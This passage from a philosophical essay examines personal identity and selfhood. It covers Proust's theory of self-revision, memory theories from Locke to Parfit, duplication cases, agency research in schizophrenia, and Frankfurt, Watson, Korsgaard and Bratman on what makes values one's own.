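Langland-Hassan suggests that a creature might get from monitoring to thinking about itself by learning a rule: if a question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the answer. The feeling of difficulty would then become a source of self-knowledge, and the animal experiments would be studies of an essential part of human metacognition. Proust finds this kind of self-knowledge shallow. For the question of the self, a more serious problem is that a creature can follow the rule only if it can already believe that it doesn't know something. The rule therefore explains how a creature discovers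 its ignorance, but not how it came to think of itself.

Monitoring also does not unite the different loops of one animal. Proust denies that any single self-representation is in charge, even in people. A monkey may judge its memory for pictures accurately and its eyesight poorly, with the two estimates connected only by occurring in the same monkey. Its thresholds do last, and they change only slowly with experience. After ten years of testing, thousands of mistakes may have made it an excellent judge of which tests to decline, even if it remembers none of those mistakes.

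## How revising one's own attitudes could make one the same person over time

Unlike the monkey, people often remember how they came to change. The irritable woman may recall the week when she first tried waiting before she answered, how it went, and why she later altered the plan. Proust's theory, which repairs a much older one, is that memories like these, together with the ability to change again, make someone the same person over time.

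### Locke's theory and its problems

According to Locke, a woman is the same person as a child who once broke a window if she can remember the event with the consciousness she had of it then. As Velleman points out in *Self to Self* (2020), this theory allows someone to lose nearly all her old attitudes and traits and remain the same person, as long as she remembers. It therefore appeals to anyone who thinks that selves can change themselves.

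Proust adds that the memory must be a first-person thought. Someone who recalls visiting Versailles has to know that she was the visitor. *Me Again* quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe making a similar point against Descartes. She complained that his position required "an identification of the same referent in different I-thoughts".

In 1785 Thomas Reid found a contradiction in Locke's theory. A boy whipped for stealing apples grows up to be an officer who remembers the whipping, and later a general who remembers being the officer but has forgotten the whipping. By Locke's test the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general must be the boy. But he can't remember the whipping, so by the same test he is not the boy. Later philosophers, including Derek Parfit, removed the contradiction by requiring only a chain of overlapping memories. The general is the boy because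 at each stage of his life he remembered enough of the one before.

A second problem concerns false memories. *Personal identity and mental time travel* (2024) gives the example of someone who sincerely claims to remember leading the Norman army at Hastings. This doesn't make him William the Conqueror, because he isn't really remembering. But the obvious reason to deny that he remembers it is that someone else led the army. If a memory is genuine only when the person who has it also had the experience, the theory uses personal identity to explain memory and memory to explain personal identity.

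Sydney Shoemaker tried to avoid the circularity by starting from apparent memory. Someone has an apparent memory "from the inside" when an event comes back to her as if she had been there, whether or not she was. He could then require that the original experience caused the apparent memory in the right way, without saying whose experience it was.

This leaves the problem of duplication. Leibniz imagined a second Earth whose inhabitants match ours in every respect, including their memories. God could tell each person from their double by location, but not by memory. Similarly, if a machine copied one woman's memories into fifty blank brains, all fifty people would remember her childhood as their own. They can't all be her, because they are fifty different people.

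Some philosophers replace the chain of memories with a story that the person tells about her life. Proust thinks this doesn't help with the duplication problem, because a machine could copy the story too. Storytellers also leave things out and use hindsight to make a life look more continuous than it was. Rau (2016), in *The Author, Not the Tale*, adds that these theories don't account for the author. Something has to select and connect the events before there can be a story, and Rau identifies the self with the system that does this.

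### The revised memory theory

In Proust's theory, being the same person over time depends on remembering that one has deliberately changed one's own mind and knowing that one can do so again. She sets three conditions for being a self.

The first is a demanding kind of metacognition. An agent must be able to set goals for her own mind and revise her earlier preferences among those goals. The irritable woman used to think it was honest to show annoyance at once. In March she decides she would rather be calm, and starts waiting a few seconds before answering.

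Next, she must form overlapping memories of these revisions. By June the woman has noticed that she stays angry for an hour after each polite answer, so she starts to shut her door in the mornings. In September she decides that some interruptions really are rude and that a little anger is justified. In June she remembers what she decided in March, and in September she remembers what she decided in June. Even if she has forgotten March by September, her memories still connect the two months through June, as they connect the stages of life of Reid's general.

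Finally, she must use these abilities and memories to redirect her mental actions. The woman remembers that waiting a few seconds improved her answers but not her mood, and she uses this to plan the autumn rather than treating waiting as a new idea.

Suppose instead that she had become calmer because her company moved to a quieter building. She would remember being irritable and notice that she no longer was. For Locke, this memory would connect her to her past as well as any other. For Proust, memory's role is to guide further revision, and this memory would contribute much less because she did not bring about the change and learned nothing from it about how to change again.

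Proust suggests that selves evolved to do this job. Once our ancestors could talk, they could make commitments, take on social roles and form complicated plans, so they needed minds that could adapt to new tasks without losing track of what they had thought before. This is plausible, but she offers no independent evidence for it.

A memory of changing one's mind is still a memory, so some of Locke's difficulties remain. The woman might seem to remember making a resolution that her sister actually made and described to her. Proust needs something like Shoemaker's causal condition to exclude such cases without requiring that the woman herself made the resolution, which would be circular. Proust does answer a broader charge of circularity, that only a self could revise its attitudes, by denying that the agent who starts revising is already a self.

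### Three levels of control

The woman's project depends on several control loops running at different speeds. Proust distinguishes three levels, each with its own cycle of command, prediction and feedback.

| Level | What it controls | The woman's case | Her feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perception and movement | Keeping her voice low | The sound of her voice |
| 2 | Plans | Answering a colleague, then returning to her work | Whether she finishes the work |
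| 3 | Values | Deciding how calm to become and whether it is worth the effort | What several months of trying have done to her temper |

Level 3 is the one that matters for the self. At this level the woman needs a model of her own dispositions to predict how a revision will turn out and compare the result with the prediction. Proust thinks most research on agency concerns the first two levels, which people share with many animals.

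The higher levels rely on the lower ones. A person can't carry out a plan without moving, or become calmer without doing particular things on particular days. But Proust calls the arrangement only a "semi-hierarchy", because the loops can also work partly on their own. A loud noise captures attention and interrupts a plan without any direction from the higher levels. The woman can imagine an apology and never make it, or answer an email without considering her values. In Proust's own example, someone can realistically plan to become a pilot only if her eyesight is good enough, so the value depends on perception. But once she is flying, she doesn't need to keep thinking of herself as a pilot.

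Level 3 could therefore fail while a person went on seeing, moving and planning normally. But the boundary between levels 2 and 3 is not sharp. Training to be a doctor is a plan, but it takes ten years and changes what the student cares about. The woman might also decide that she revises her values too often. Proust has no fourth level for this, so level 3 would have to monitor itself.

### The ideal self and the actual self

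Since every loop has a command half and a monitoring half, Proust thinks a person can know herself in two ways. Through the command half, the woman knows herself as someone trying to be calm, which is her ideal self. Through the monitoring half, she knows herself as someone who was still angry an hour later, which is her actual self. The ideal and actual selves are not two parts of her. When a person reaches for a cup, she seldom distinguishes the movement she intended from the one she made, and the difference matters only when something goes wrong.

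People can be mistaken about both. A man may sincerely say he is working on his temper although no outburst has ever led him to do anything differently, so the ideal he describes plays no part in how he controls himself. Proust says that people also don't know who they are if they judge themselves by diplomas, recognition or the reports of friends, because the proper way to know themselves is through revising their attitudes. This seems too strict. The woman's colleagues may notice before she does that she has become calmer, and she would be foolish to ignore this because it came from them.

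### Two copies of one person

Proust believes her theory solves the duplication problem. She argues that if someone copied a person's thoughts into another mind, each of the two would "re-individuate herself" by revising her beliefs to act in her own surroundings, with her own body.

Suppose a machine scans the irritable woman while she sleeps on Monday night and builds an exact copy of her in an identical flat across town. Call the woman who wakes in the old flat Ruth and the one who wakes in the new flat Nora. Both remember the resolution in March and the closed door in June, and both intend to keep trying. On Tuesday a colleague shouts at Ruth, and she decides that she has been too patient. Nora has a quiet day and decides to apologise to someone she snapped at last week. Each decision changes only the attitudes of the woman who makes it. By the evening they have different plans and different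 memories of changing their minds.

There are now clearly two people, but revision probably didn't make them two. Each could control only her own thoughts from the moment she woke, before she had revised anything. Even if they happened to make exactly the same revisions all week, there would still be two of them. They are distinct because each set of control loops runs in a separate body and brain, and reflexive control depends on that separation rather than creating it.

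The theory also doesn't determine which of them, if either, is the woman who went to bed on Monday. Both have overlapping memories of her revisions and use them to plan. If meeting the three conditions were enough, both would be her, which is impossible because Ruth is not Nora. The dividing bacterium raised the same difficulty for theories of biological continuity.

The natural answer is that Ruth is the original, because her brain made the earlier revisions and Nora's didn't exist at the time. On this answer, the brain's continued existence settles who is who, and revision explains at most what kind of thing has continued. Rau would support the answer, since he holds that a self lasts as long as the brain that realises it. But it wouldn't help if the machine had destroyed the sleeping woman and built two copies.

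Parfit responded by giving up the search for the original. He accepted that psychological connections can branch, and concluded that they can give a person what she wants from survival even though they are not identity. If the woman had known about the machine on Sunday, she might reasonably have cared whether each of the two would carry on her project. Proust can't simply adopt this view, because she claims that revision secures numerical identity, meaning that there is exactly one person who did the earlier revising. Her theory is more convincing about ordinary lives, in which nobody branches, than about duplication.

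### Whether there is one thing that revises itself

Velleman doubts that there is any single thing for such a theory to explain. In "She accidentally cut herself", the "self" in "herself" indicates that the woman cut the same person who did the cutting, and doesn't name a part of her. He thinks the noun "self" works the same way in philosophy, indicating that someone is thinking of, controlling or remembering the person who does the thinking, controlling or remembering.

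Velleman describes three ways people present themselves to themselves. The first is a self-image, which resembles a photograph with "This is me" written on the back. The irritable woman's self-image includes her name, her job and her temper. The second is the link to past and future selves. When she remembers a meeting as she saw it from her chair, the memory has an unseen viewer at its centre, and she thinks of that viewer as "me". Anticipation links her to her future self in a similar way. The third is self-government, as when she acts on her understanding of what she is doing. Each involves a self in some sense, but Velleman sees no reason why a single component of her should play all three roles.

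To show what happens when philosophers confuse them, he discusses some fundamentalist Christian students who found a class on same-sex marriage threatening to their identities. If they changed their minds, they would also have to change much of what they believed about themselves, and for a time they might not know who they were. But they would still exist. They would have lost a self-image, and could in time form another.

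A person acts on herself when she controls her breathing, her attention or her spending. But according to an objection Proust reports, this reflexivity doesn't give access to a single entity. The objection challenges any theory that derives a self from self-control.

She replies that one level of control has to harmonize the others. Someone whose perceptions, intentions and thoughts conflicted could not deal consistently with other people or with the world. She says the required unity comes from the mind revising itself.

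People need some coordination, but it can be patchy. The woman may revise her temper carefully for years and never apply the same scrutiny to her spending. Her two histories of revision would then have little in common except that both were hers. Velleman could also accept that level 3 exists but treat it as an ability a person has, rather than as the thing that lasts. The woman can remember being stung by a wasp at four, before she could revise any values, and on his view that memory gives her a past self just as any other memory does.

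Still, Proust identifies a real connection between two of the roles he separates. Memories of earlier revisions help the woman govern herself now, and next year she will use memories of what she decides now. The self-image is less closely tied to either role, as Proust concedes when she says people can be deluded about who they are.

### Infants, amnesia and people who seldom change

If having a self consists in revising one's attitudes, infants don't yet have a self. Proust accepts this and calls an agent at that stage a mind rather than a self. She says the same of non-human primates, which she compares to Harry Frankfurt's "wantons", creatures that act on their desires without caring which desires move them. When an adult says "I was born in Leeds", on this theory the sentence is true of the organism but not of the person, who developed gradually after the birth.

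Amnesia is harder for the theory. Suppose an illness leaves the irritable woman unable to form new memories lasting more than a few minutes. She can still hold back a rude answer, and she may remember the resolution she made in March. But tomorrow she won't remember anything she decides today, so she can't build on it. She could keep a notebook, but to use an entry such as "I have decided to apologise" she would have to realise that she wrote it herself, as Perry had to realise that he was the shopper with the torn sack.

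Proust's idea that a self decays without revision describes part of what the woman has lost. It doesn't establish whether the person her family visits is the one who fell ill, though they will hardly doubt that she is. Rau's theory handles the case better. He describes the self as a system of self-monitoring functions that produces memories, so damage to memory is a malfunction in one part of the system while other parts keep working. But Rau also holds that questions about the self are separate from questions about personal identity. Anyone who uses his theory to explain the case therefore gives up the claim that revision makes someone the same person.

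Some people hardly ever change, such as a man who has been patient since he was twenty and sees no reason to be otherwise. Proust can say that he is a person because he has the disposition to revise his attitudes, even if he seldom uses it. She also counts ordinary things as mental actions, such as learning a fact or finishing a book before making a phone call. If these are enough, almost every adult qualifies. But such ordinary examples make it less clear why monkeys, which can judge when to trust their memories, don't qualify too. If only revising values counts, monkeys are excluded, but the patient man has little of what is supposed to make him a person.

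### Schizophrenia and the comparator

Proust treats the symptoms of schizophrenia as a test of her theory, because damage to one level of control should affect the sense of self in a predictable way. She quotes a patient who said, "Thoughts have been put in my head that do not belong to me." Another patient pointed at two people in turn and told each, "I am you." Others are convinced that they have no self.

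Frith's explanation relies on the comparison Gallagher describes between predicted and actual movements. Frith proposed that this comparison fails in some patients, so their own movements surprise them and feel like someone else's doing.

Healthy people find it hard to tickle themselves, which fits the model, in which the brain turns down sensations it has predicted. In 2000 Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Frith and colleagues tested whether this is also true of psychiatric patients. Participants felt touches on the left palm that either they or an experimenter produced. Fifteen healthy people found their own touches weaker and less ticklish than the experimenter's, and so did 23 patients who had no hallucinations or feelings of outside control. Fifteen patients with such symptoms felt no such difference. Not all the patients had schizophrenia, so the effect seemed to depend more on the symptoms than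 on the diagnosis.

The feeling of direct control also depends on timing. Champagne (2011), in *Can "I" prevent you from entering my mind?*, cites experiments in which it began to fade once feedback was more than about 150 milliseconds late. When the timing is right, the feeling can extend beyond the body. NASA engineers who operated a distant robot through virtual-reality goggles came to feel that its arms were theirs, and one worried that if he dropped a wrench it would land on his leg. A comparator can therefore detect what a person controls, but it doesn't by itself determine where her self ends.

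Marc Jeannerod started instead from the fact that the brain simulates an action in much the same way whether a person performs it or watches somebody else perform it. Because these representations are shared, the brain needs further information to tell whose action it is. In 1997 Elena Daprati, Jeannerod, Proust and colleagues asked people to move a gloved hand that they could see only on a screen. Sometimes the screen showed the experimenter's gloved hand instead. When it made the same movement as theirs, healthy participants sometimes took it for their own, and patients with delusions or hallucinations did so more often. This error is the opposite of feeling that someone else controls one's own hand. Jeannerod's theory can explain both errors as confusions about whose action it is, whereas a broken comparator most directly explains the feeling of outside control.

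A person can also infer afterwards that she caused something. Scientific American's *Schizophrenia Muddles One's Sense of Control* distinguishes this inference from prediction, and in 2010 Martin Voss and colleagues published an experiment that could separate the two. Participants pressed a key and then judged when they had pressed it. A tone followed half the presses in some blocks of trials and three quarters in others. When a tone was likely, healthy participants judged the press to be later, closer to the expected tone, even on trials when no tone came, so they must have been predicting it. Patients with schizophrenia shifted their judgements mainly when the tone actually sounded, which suggests that they relied on inference.

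### From movements to thoughts

Frith thought that a failed comparator could also explain inserted thoughts. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* (Lukitsch, 2025) reviews why most theorists gave up this idea. A person can predict where her arm will go, but if she predicts that she will think "it is raining", she is already thinking it. Somebody else can lift her arm, but nobody can move her thoughts in the same direct way, so it isn't obvious why a check on whose thoughts they are would have evolved. A comparator might still keep her thinking on track. But if she were conscious of its predictions, she would be aware of each thought twice, and if she weren't, the mechanism might be redundant, because people can already notice when their thoughts wander.

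Lukitsch tries to defend the unified theory by changing what it explains. On his account, the sense of agency develops as a person overcomes errors over time, as when she keeps her balance on rocky ground, and it includes a feeling of effort. It is not a perception that her prediction came true. Thinking can involve effort and errors of this kind, so the same mechanism could produce a sense of agency in both thought and bodily action. This account fits Proust's examples of mental action, such as trying to stay calm, better than it fits inserted thoughts, because most ordinary thoughts arrive without effort and still don't feel like anyone else's.

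Even for movements, a missing sense of agency is not enough to explain the delusion. Gallagher points out that a woman whose arm moves in a way she didn't predict could conclude that she has a muscle spasm, and proposes that patients attribute a thought to someone else when they reflect on it afterwards. Champagne replies that the reflection is then what really explains the delusion. Without it, thoughts that appeared unexpectedly might just as well make someone feel all-powerful.

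### How well the three levels explain the symptoms

Proust explains this further step. In her view, patients who feel controlled have an intact level 1 but a disturbance at level 2, which monitors action. Suppose a patient lifts a cup. The sensations from his arm feel like his because level 1 is working, but they don't feel like the expected result of what he wanted to do. To resolve the conflict, level 3 produces a model of the sort of agent he has become, in which someone else has invaded his self. When the fault at level 2 instead makes a patient feel that he controls other people's movements, level 3 produces a model of a self that has expanded to include them.

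She adds that such patients usually keep their memories and a sense of their own history, and that her theory predicts this. The observation is useful because it shows that people can lose the feeling of controlling an action without losing the memory of their past. But other theories also predict this, including Frith's, because his comparator has nothing to do with remembering one's childhood.

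In a later chapter, *Agency in schizophrenia from a control theory viewpoint*, Proust distinguishes three comparators. One depends on motivation and emotion and gives people the sense of being the subject of a thought. Another produces the sense of agency. A patient could therefore have a conscious thought without feeling that he was its author.

*Metacognition*, a March 2022 technical commentary from the Australian research institute NeuRA, reports high-quality evidence that people with schizophrenia have an impaired sense of agency. It also reports that patients who hear voices are worse than other patients at recognising what came from themselves, but just as good at recognising new items. This suggests that their difficulty is not simply poor memory.

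Recent studies make it less likely that the problem starts where Proust located it. In *Dissecting Sense of Agency in Schizophrenia*, Rossetti, Musco and colleagues (2025) measured intentional binding, the tendency to judge a voluntary action and its effect to be closer together in time than they were. Healthy participants showed this tendency, especially when the delay was short, but patients did not. The difference varied with hallucinations, delusions and errors in judging time, and medication did not seem to explain it. According to *Errors or Adaptations?*, a critical review, the team attributes the core problem to weak low-level predictions of one's own actions and considers exaggerated feelings of control a secondary effect. These predictions belong to Proust's level 1, which she took to be intact. The tickling experiment also suggests that level 1 is impaired. Proust could reply that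 level 1 needs to work only well enough for the patient to feel that the arm is his, but she would have to give up the claim that it is intact.

However, intentional binding is a doubtful measure of agency. *Errors or Adaptations?* points out that sexual arousal and depressive traits also reduce it, and many people with schizophrenia are depressed. A patient's binding could therefore disappear because of exhaustion rather than faulty predictions. Judging by its title, *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* also denies that the feeling of control comes from a match between prediction and result. In *Reduced sensory attenuation is related to aberrant interoceptive influences on intentional binding* (2025), healthy people who dampened self-caused sensations more also showed a stronger influence of the heartbeat on binding. The relationship was not significant in patients.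 Signals from inside the body may therefore contribute to the sense of agency, but a correlation can't show that they cause the symptoms.

Humpston (2017), in *The paradoxical self*, reverses the order of explanation, holding that schizophrenia begins with a disturbance of pre-reflective self-awareness, the basic sense of being the subject of one's experience, and that inserted thoughts and the loss of agency result from it. On her account, a patient attends so intensely to his own experience that his thoughts become almost like things he hears, while his feeling of being present as the one who has them weakens. Humpston and other theorists call this basic sense "ipseity", whereas Proust uses the word for remaining the same person through change. If they are right, schizophrenia is better evidence about the subject of experience than about the person who persists through change.

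The experiments can't decide this because they measure touches, hand movements and key presses over a few seconds. None of them tests whether patients can remember revising their values and use those memories to plan, which is what level 3 is for. People with borderline personality disorder might provide a better test. According to Humpston, the disorder often affects a person's identity or life story but leaves the basic sense of being a subject intact, and one study found no relationship between its symptoms and scores on an interview about the self-disturbances typical of schizophrenia. If Proust is right, people whose values and plans keep changing should have trouble connecting one revision to the next, even though they never doubt that their thoughts are their own.

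## What makes a value one's own and keeps it stable

If the irritable woman adopted her manager's standard of civility without thinking about it, every loop in Proust's theory could still work. She could notice when she had been short with someone, change her method and remember having changed it, all in pursuit of her manager's goal.

Flexible behaviour doesn't make a goal one's own. When someone tries to swat an insect, it flies somewhere harder to reach and keeps adjusting its escape to the circumstances. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, calls this intelligent behaviour, but adds that the insect doesn't deliberate. It can't ask whether it should act on its urge to flee.

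Ismael (2014), in *On Being Someone*, makes a related distinction between self-organisation and self-governance. In a termite colony or a crowd, order arises because each member responds to the others, with no one in control. A self-governing system, such as a society with elections, pools its information and has a procedure for weighing competing claims and deciding what is best for the whole. In a person, the claims come from appetites and drives, and deliberation weighs them. Ismael counts even a thoughtless habit as something the person does, if that person could bring it under deliberation. By this test, the woman's politeness is her own doing, while her digestion is not. But a central procedure doesn't guarantee that the standards it applies are the system's own, since a country can hold elections under a constitution that a foreign power wrote.

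### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Frankfurt gave an influential answer in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) explains that his answer starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A wish to smoke is a first-order desire, and a wish to be rid of that wish is a second-order one. The most important second-order desires are those Frankfurt calls volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to move her to act. A man curious about addiction may want to know what craving heroin feels like without wanting to take any. He has a second-order desire but no volition in favour of the craving.

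Proust compares non-human primates to wantons, who have no second-order volitions at all. Frankfurt also counts small children as wantons, and uses drug addicts to illustrate the difference between having such volitions and lacking them. The unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't want to act on that desire, and when he does, he acts against his own will. The wanton addict has the same craving and doesn't care whether he acts on it. A willing addict is glad to have the craving and wouldn't want to lose it.

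The willing addict would take the drug even if he hated it, so he cannot control his craving. The moral philosopher Scanlon explains that, on Frankfurt's theory, this addict acts freely and is responsible for taking the drug. He still lacks free will on this theory, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on only by coincidence. Making a desire one's own is therefore different from being able to change it. The irritable woman, for example, might be unable to give up her civility and still be wholly in favour of it.

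In the later lectures, Frankfurt describes this attitude as identification. He argues that a desire presents a person with the problem of whether to accept it, but doesn't automatically give him a reason to satisfy it. If a loving father had a sudden, inexplicable desire to kill his son, he would have no reason to do it, not even a weak one that his love outweighed. By rejecting the desire, he makes it external to himself. If it overpowered him anyway, Frankfurt says, it would rule him without authority, as a tyrant does.

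Frankfurt says people become responsible for their characters by accepting certain traits as their own, however they acquired them. He rejects Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to produce them. Proust would give little weight to a woman's calmness if it resulted from an office move, but Frankfurt would let her make it her own by welcoming it.

Frankfurt also allows that outside causes or blind chance could bring a person's desires into harmony. This is harder to accept. If the manager hypnotised the woman into wanting to be civil and being glad that she wanted it, her attitudes would have the right structure. Most people would still judge, from how she came to have the value, that the manager had imposed it on her.

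### Watson's regress

In *Free Agency*, the philosopher Gary Watson (1975) asks why a second-order volition should count as the person's own view. The irritable woman wants to snap at a colleague and wants that desire not to move her to act, but this second want is also only a desire. Suppose she also wants to be someone who stands up for herself, and so wants her anger to move her to act. Her second-order desires now conflict, and adding a third-order desire to settle the conflict raises the same question again. Someone could be a wanton about her higher-order desires, not caring which of them prevails.

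Frankfurt foresaw the regress. He wrote in 1971 that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders of desire and leaves no further question. Watson finds this arbitrary, because refusing to go any higher doesn't explain why the last desire has any special connection with the person.

Watson distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, yet see nothing good in doing so. Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, define a good and defensible life. In his view, she acts freely when these values determine what she does.

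This gives a test for standards that come from other people. Watson describes a man who was raised to believe that divorce is always wrong and still feels an aversion to it, although he sees no justification for staying married. He expresses the aversion in the language of values and feels guilty when he goes against it, but it isn't one of his values. Similarly, if the irritable woman thought calmly about the manager's standard and found no reason for it, her discomfort at raising her voice would be a product of training. If she concluded that her colleagues deserve patience, the standard would be hers even though she first heard it from the manager.

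Watson also thinks that Frankfurt misdescribes practical thinking. In his view, people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, rather than by inspecting their desires and choosing among them. They then want the corresponding desire to prevail because of their answer. The woman can ask whether her colleague deserves a civil reply without thinking about her own anger. If this is right, someone can have values of her own before she represents her desires as desires. She still needs some idea of what is worth doing, which a monkey doesn't need in order to decline a memory test.

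One can ask why a judgement of worth should have any more authority than a desire, and the regress might then seem to return. Watson answers that a person can reject some of her values only by relying on others. If she tried to step back from all of them together, she would have no standpoint from which to judge anything and would lose her identity as an agent. This is a good reason to connect her agency with her values as a whole, but it doesn't establish that any particular value, such as calmness, is essential to her.

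Frankfurt also objects, reasonably, that a person can judge something valuable and take no interest in it because it doesn't fit into her life. The woman may sincerely think learning Greek is worthwhile and never feel she has let herself down by not doing it. Watson partly allows for this, since he says an alleged value that never inclined anyone to act would not be a value. But a slight inclination to learn Greek would still matter far less in her life than calmness does.

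### Wholeheartedness and care

Peeters describes one of Frankfurt's replies to Watson, an analogy with arithmetic from the essay *Identification and Wholeheartedness*. Someone who adds up a column of figures can check the result, then check the check, and so on forever. If they get the same answer twice and have no reason to expect a different one, it isn't arbitrary to stop. In the same way, the woman can stop questioning her wish to be calm when she finds no conflict and expects none. By deciding in its favour, she makes the wish fully her own.

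The decision might itself seem to need endorsement. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt therefore appealed to satisfaction, which he defined as the absence of any tendency to change one's condition. Satisfaction is not a further attitude that the woman has to adopt, so it cannot start another regress. Peeters considers satisfaction too weak, and too passive for a theory on which people actively make themselves who they are. After months of arguments at work, for example, the woman might be too exhausted to want to change anything, but this would not prove that she endorses all her desires.

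Frankfurt's ideal is to be wholehearted, with no conflict between what moves a person and what she wants to be moved by. David Velleman doubts that this is healthy. Peeters recounts Velleman's example of Freud's patient the Rat Man, who loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman argues that the patient became ill because he tried to cut himself off from the hatred, which is what Frankfurt seems to recommend. Frankfurt answered that repression hides a feeling from consciousness, while rejecting a desire does not. The irritable woman's project supports this distinction, since she has to keep noticing her anger to find out whether her method is working.

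A person may not have to resolve every conflict. Levine's *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?* reports Frankfurt's claim that a severe enough conflict between a person's second-order desires "destroys him as a person" because it leaves him a bystander to his own motives. Levine prefers to treat freedom as a matter of degree. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* goes further and objects to treating harmony as the standard of psychological health and consistency as an ethical ideal. A woman torn between nursing her father and keeping a job she loves may be right to feel torn, because both matter. If she became wholehearted by no longer caring about one of them, she would be more unified but not obviously better at governing herself.

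Caring is a more promising idea for a theory of self-regulation, because it concerns what happens over time. Frankfurt contrasts it with an idle wish to flick away a crumb. Someone may be willing to act on that wish but wouldn't mind if it vanished. When she cares about something, she wants to go on wanting it. She regards neglecting the desire as a lapse, and is disposed to revive it if it starts to fade.

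Caring therefore resembles a control loop whose target is one of the person's own desires. If the woman cares about being civil and notices that she no longer minds being rude, she will see this as a problem and perhaps remind herself of the colleague she once reduced to tears. She is protecting her standard as well as her performance by it, whereas a thermostat does nothing to restore its old setting when the dial slips. Frankfurt says that accepting one's motives makes a person coherent at a given moment, while caring integrates her across time.

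A person need not have chosen what she cares about. Frankfurt calls love a form of caring that no one can start or stop simply by deciding to. He believes that people love their own lives, presumably because of natural selection, and that this love gives them reasons to act, though it is not itself based on reasons. He argues that nobody could choose all her concerns from a neutral position. To find out whether something is important, she has to know whether the difference it makes is important, and she can answer that only if she already cares about something.

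So a target can be a person's own even if she didn't set it. A father may be as unable to stop loving his daughter as an unwilling addict is to stop craving a drug. But the father's love is his own because he is committed to it, while the addict would get rid of his craving if he could. This commitment separates a person's own values, in Frankfurt's sense, from the norms of survival that follow from a cell's metabolism, since a cell takes no attitude to its norms.

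### Korsgaard on making oneself an agent

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives principles the central role that Frankfurt gives to care. Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, explains that Korsgaard's argument begins with the difference between people and other animals. On her view, an animal's instincts usually determine how it responds to a threat, but a person can notice the impulse to run and ask whether she should. Self-consciousness separates her from the impulse, so she needs some principle to answer the question.

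The principle a person acts on must be her own, because she would have no reason to accept one that someone else imposed. It must also unify her. Korsgaard's example is Jeremy, a student who keeps leaving things half done because something else catches his attention. A person who followed every whim like this would be "a mere heap" of impulses, and no one would count as the author of her actions. In the abstract of a related essay, Korsgaard says that an action must come from the person as a whole rather than from a force working in her. A person makes herself into the agent who acts by choosing on principle.

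The principles often depend on what Korsgaard calls practical identities, such as roles, relationships and citizenship. Carlsmith, in *Choice and Practical Identity in Korsgaard's Ethics*, quotes her definition of them as "descriptions under which you value yourself and find your life worth living". The irritable woman might think of herself as a good colleague, and so reject the principle of answering every interruption with whatever she feels at the time. If she values herself only as an obedient employee, the manager's standard may also pass this test. Korsgaard can ask her to reflect further on whether she endorses that identity, but that again raises the question of when reflection may stop.

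An obvious objection is that the woman must already be an agent to make the choice that makes her one. Korsgaard herself calls this the paradox of self-constitution. And if her first choice did make her an agent, she would apparently not need later choices to do so.

Korsgaard replies that self-constitution is as much maintenance as creation. She compares it to a giraffe's life, which consists in being a giraffe and continuing to be one. The giraffe doesn't have to exist before it starts living, and it doesn't finish making itself before it starts to live. A person likewise maintains herself as an agent by acting on principle for as long as she lives.

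This leaves the question of how anyone acts on principle for the first time. Chappell answers by comparing it to learning to read. A child who couldn't read in May and can in August may have no exact first day of reading, and the ability to act on principle can develop just as gradually. A three-year-old who sometimes remembers not to hit her brother is partly able to act on principle.

The reply removes the need for a fully formed agent at the start, but the three-year-old already has a body, a brain and some awareness of her own impulses. Korsgaard's argument relies on that awareness, because self-consciousness creates the division that principles are supposed to repair. She therefore explains how a self-conscious creature could make itself a unified agent, but not how it became self-conscious.

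Unity also seems possible without moral goodness. Chappell discusses the painter Gauguin, who might have unified his life best by leaving his family to paint in Tahiti. A bad principle can still be someone's own and unify her life.

### Bratman on policies

Michael Bratman starts from the ordinary human habit of planning. If the woman plans in January to visit her sister in June, she can book time off and turn down other invitations. The plan would be useless if she reconsidered it every morning. A policy is a plan for a type of occasion. For example, she might plan to wait a few seconds whenever someone interrupts her.

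Bratman uses the term "self-governing policies" for a person's policies about which of her desires to treat as reasons when she decides what to do. The woman might adopt a policy of giving no weight to her wish to get even. She would still feel the wish after a rude remark, but she wouldn't treat it as a reason for a rude reply. On this view, identifying with a desire means deciding to treat it as a reason, and then doing so.

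Watson could ask why a policy should have more authority than any other state of mind. Bratman answers by pointing to what policies do. The woman's policy connects what she decided in March with how she behaves in June and what she plans for the autumn. Philosophers in Locke's tradition count the link between forming an intention and later carrying it out as one of the connections that make someone the same person over time. Because a self-governing policy helps to maintain these connections, it has a stronger claim than a passing wish to settle where she stands.

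The policy's authority therefore depends partly on its stability. If the woman changed her policy with her mood, it could not coordinate what she does in March with what she does in June, and it would have no more authority to represent her than the mood did. Bratman also requires, in a version of Frankfurt's satisfaction, that the policy not conflict with her other policies about what to treat as a reason.

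This is a better answer to the regress than another layer of desires, because the policy has a different role from the desires it governs. But that role alone doesn't guarantee that she has thought well. Someone could spend fifty years organizing her life around a policy of never trusting strangers. Bratman's account also has the duplication problem, since Ruth and Nora would wake up with the same policies.

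### Stability without rigidity

A value can last because a person keeps finding it worth having, or because she cannot respond to anything that counts against it. Suppose the woman waits five seconds before she answers, and a colleague bursts in to ask where the fire extinguisher is. If she still waits, she is consistent, but she has lost sight of why she wanted to be calm.

Models that treat the mind as a dynamical system often represent stability as an attractor, a state the system tends to return to after a disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. White (2022), in *On a Possible Basis for Metaphysical Self Development*, proposes that a constant sense of self emerges in this way during adolescence, around an ideal that then guides the person's life and is associated with inviolable values. An attractor could explain why someone returns to her ideals after a setback,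 but it would explain a smoker's relapse equally well, so the tendency to return to a state is not enough to distinguish a value from a compulsion.

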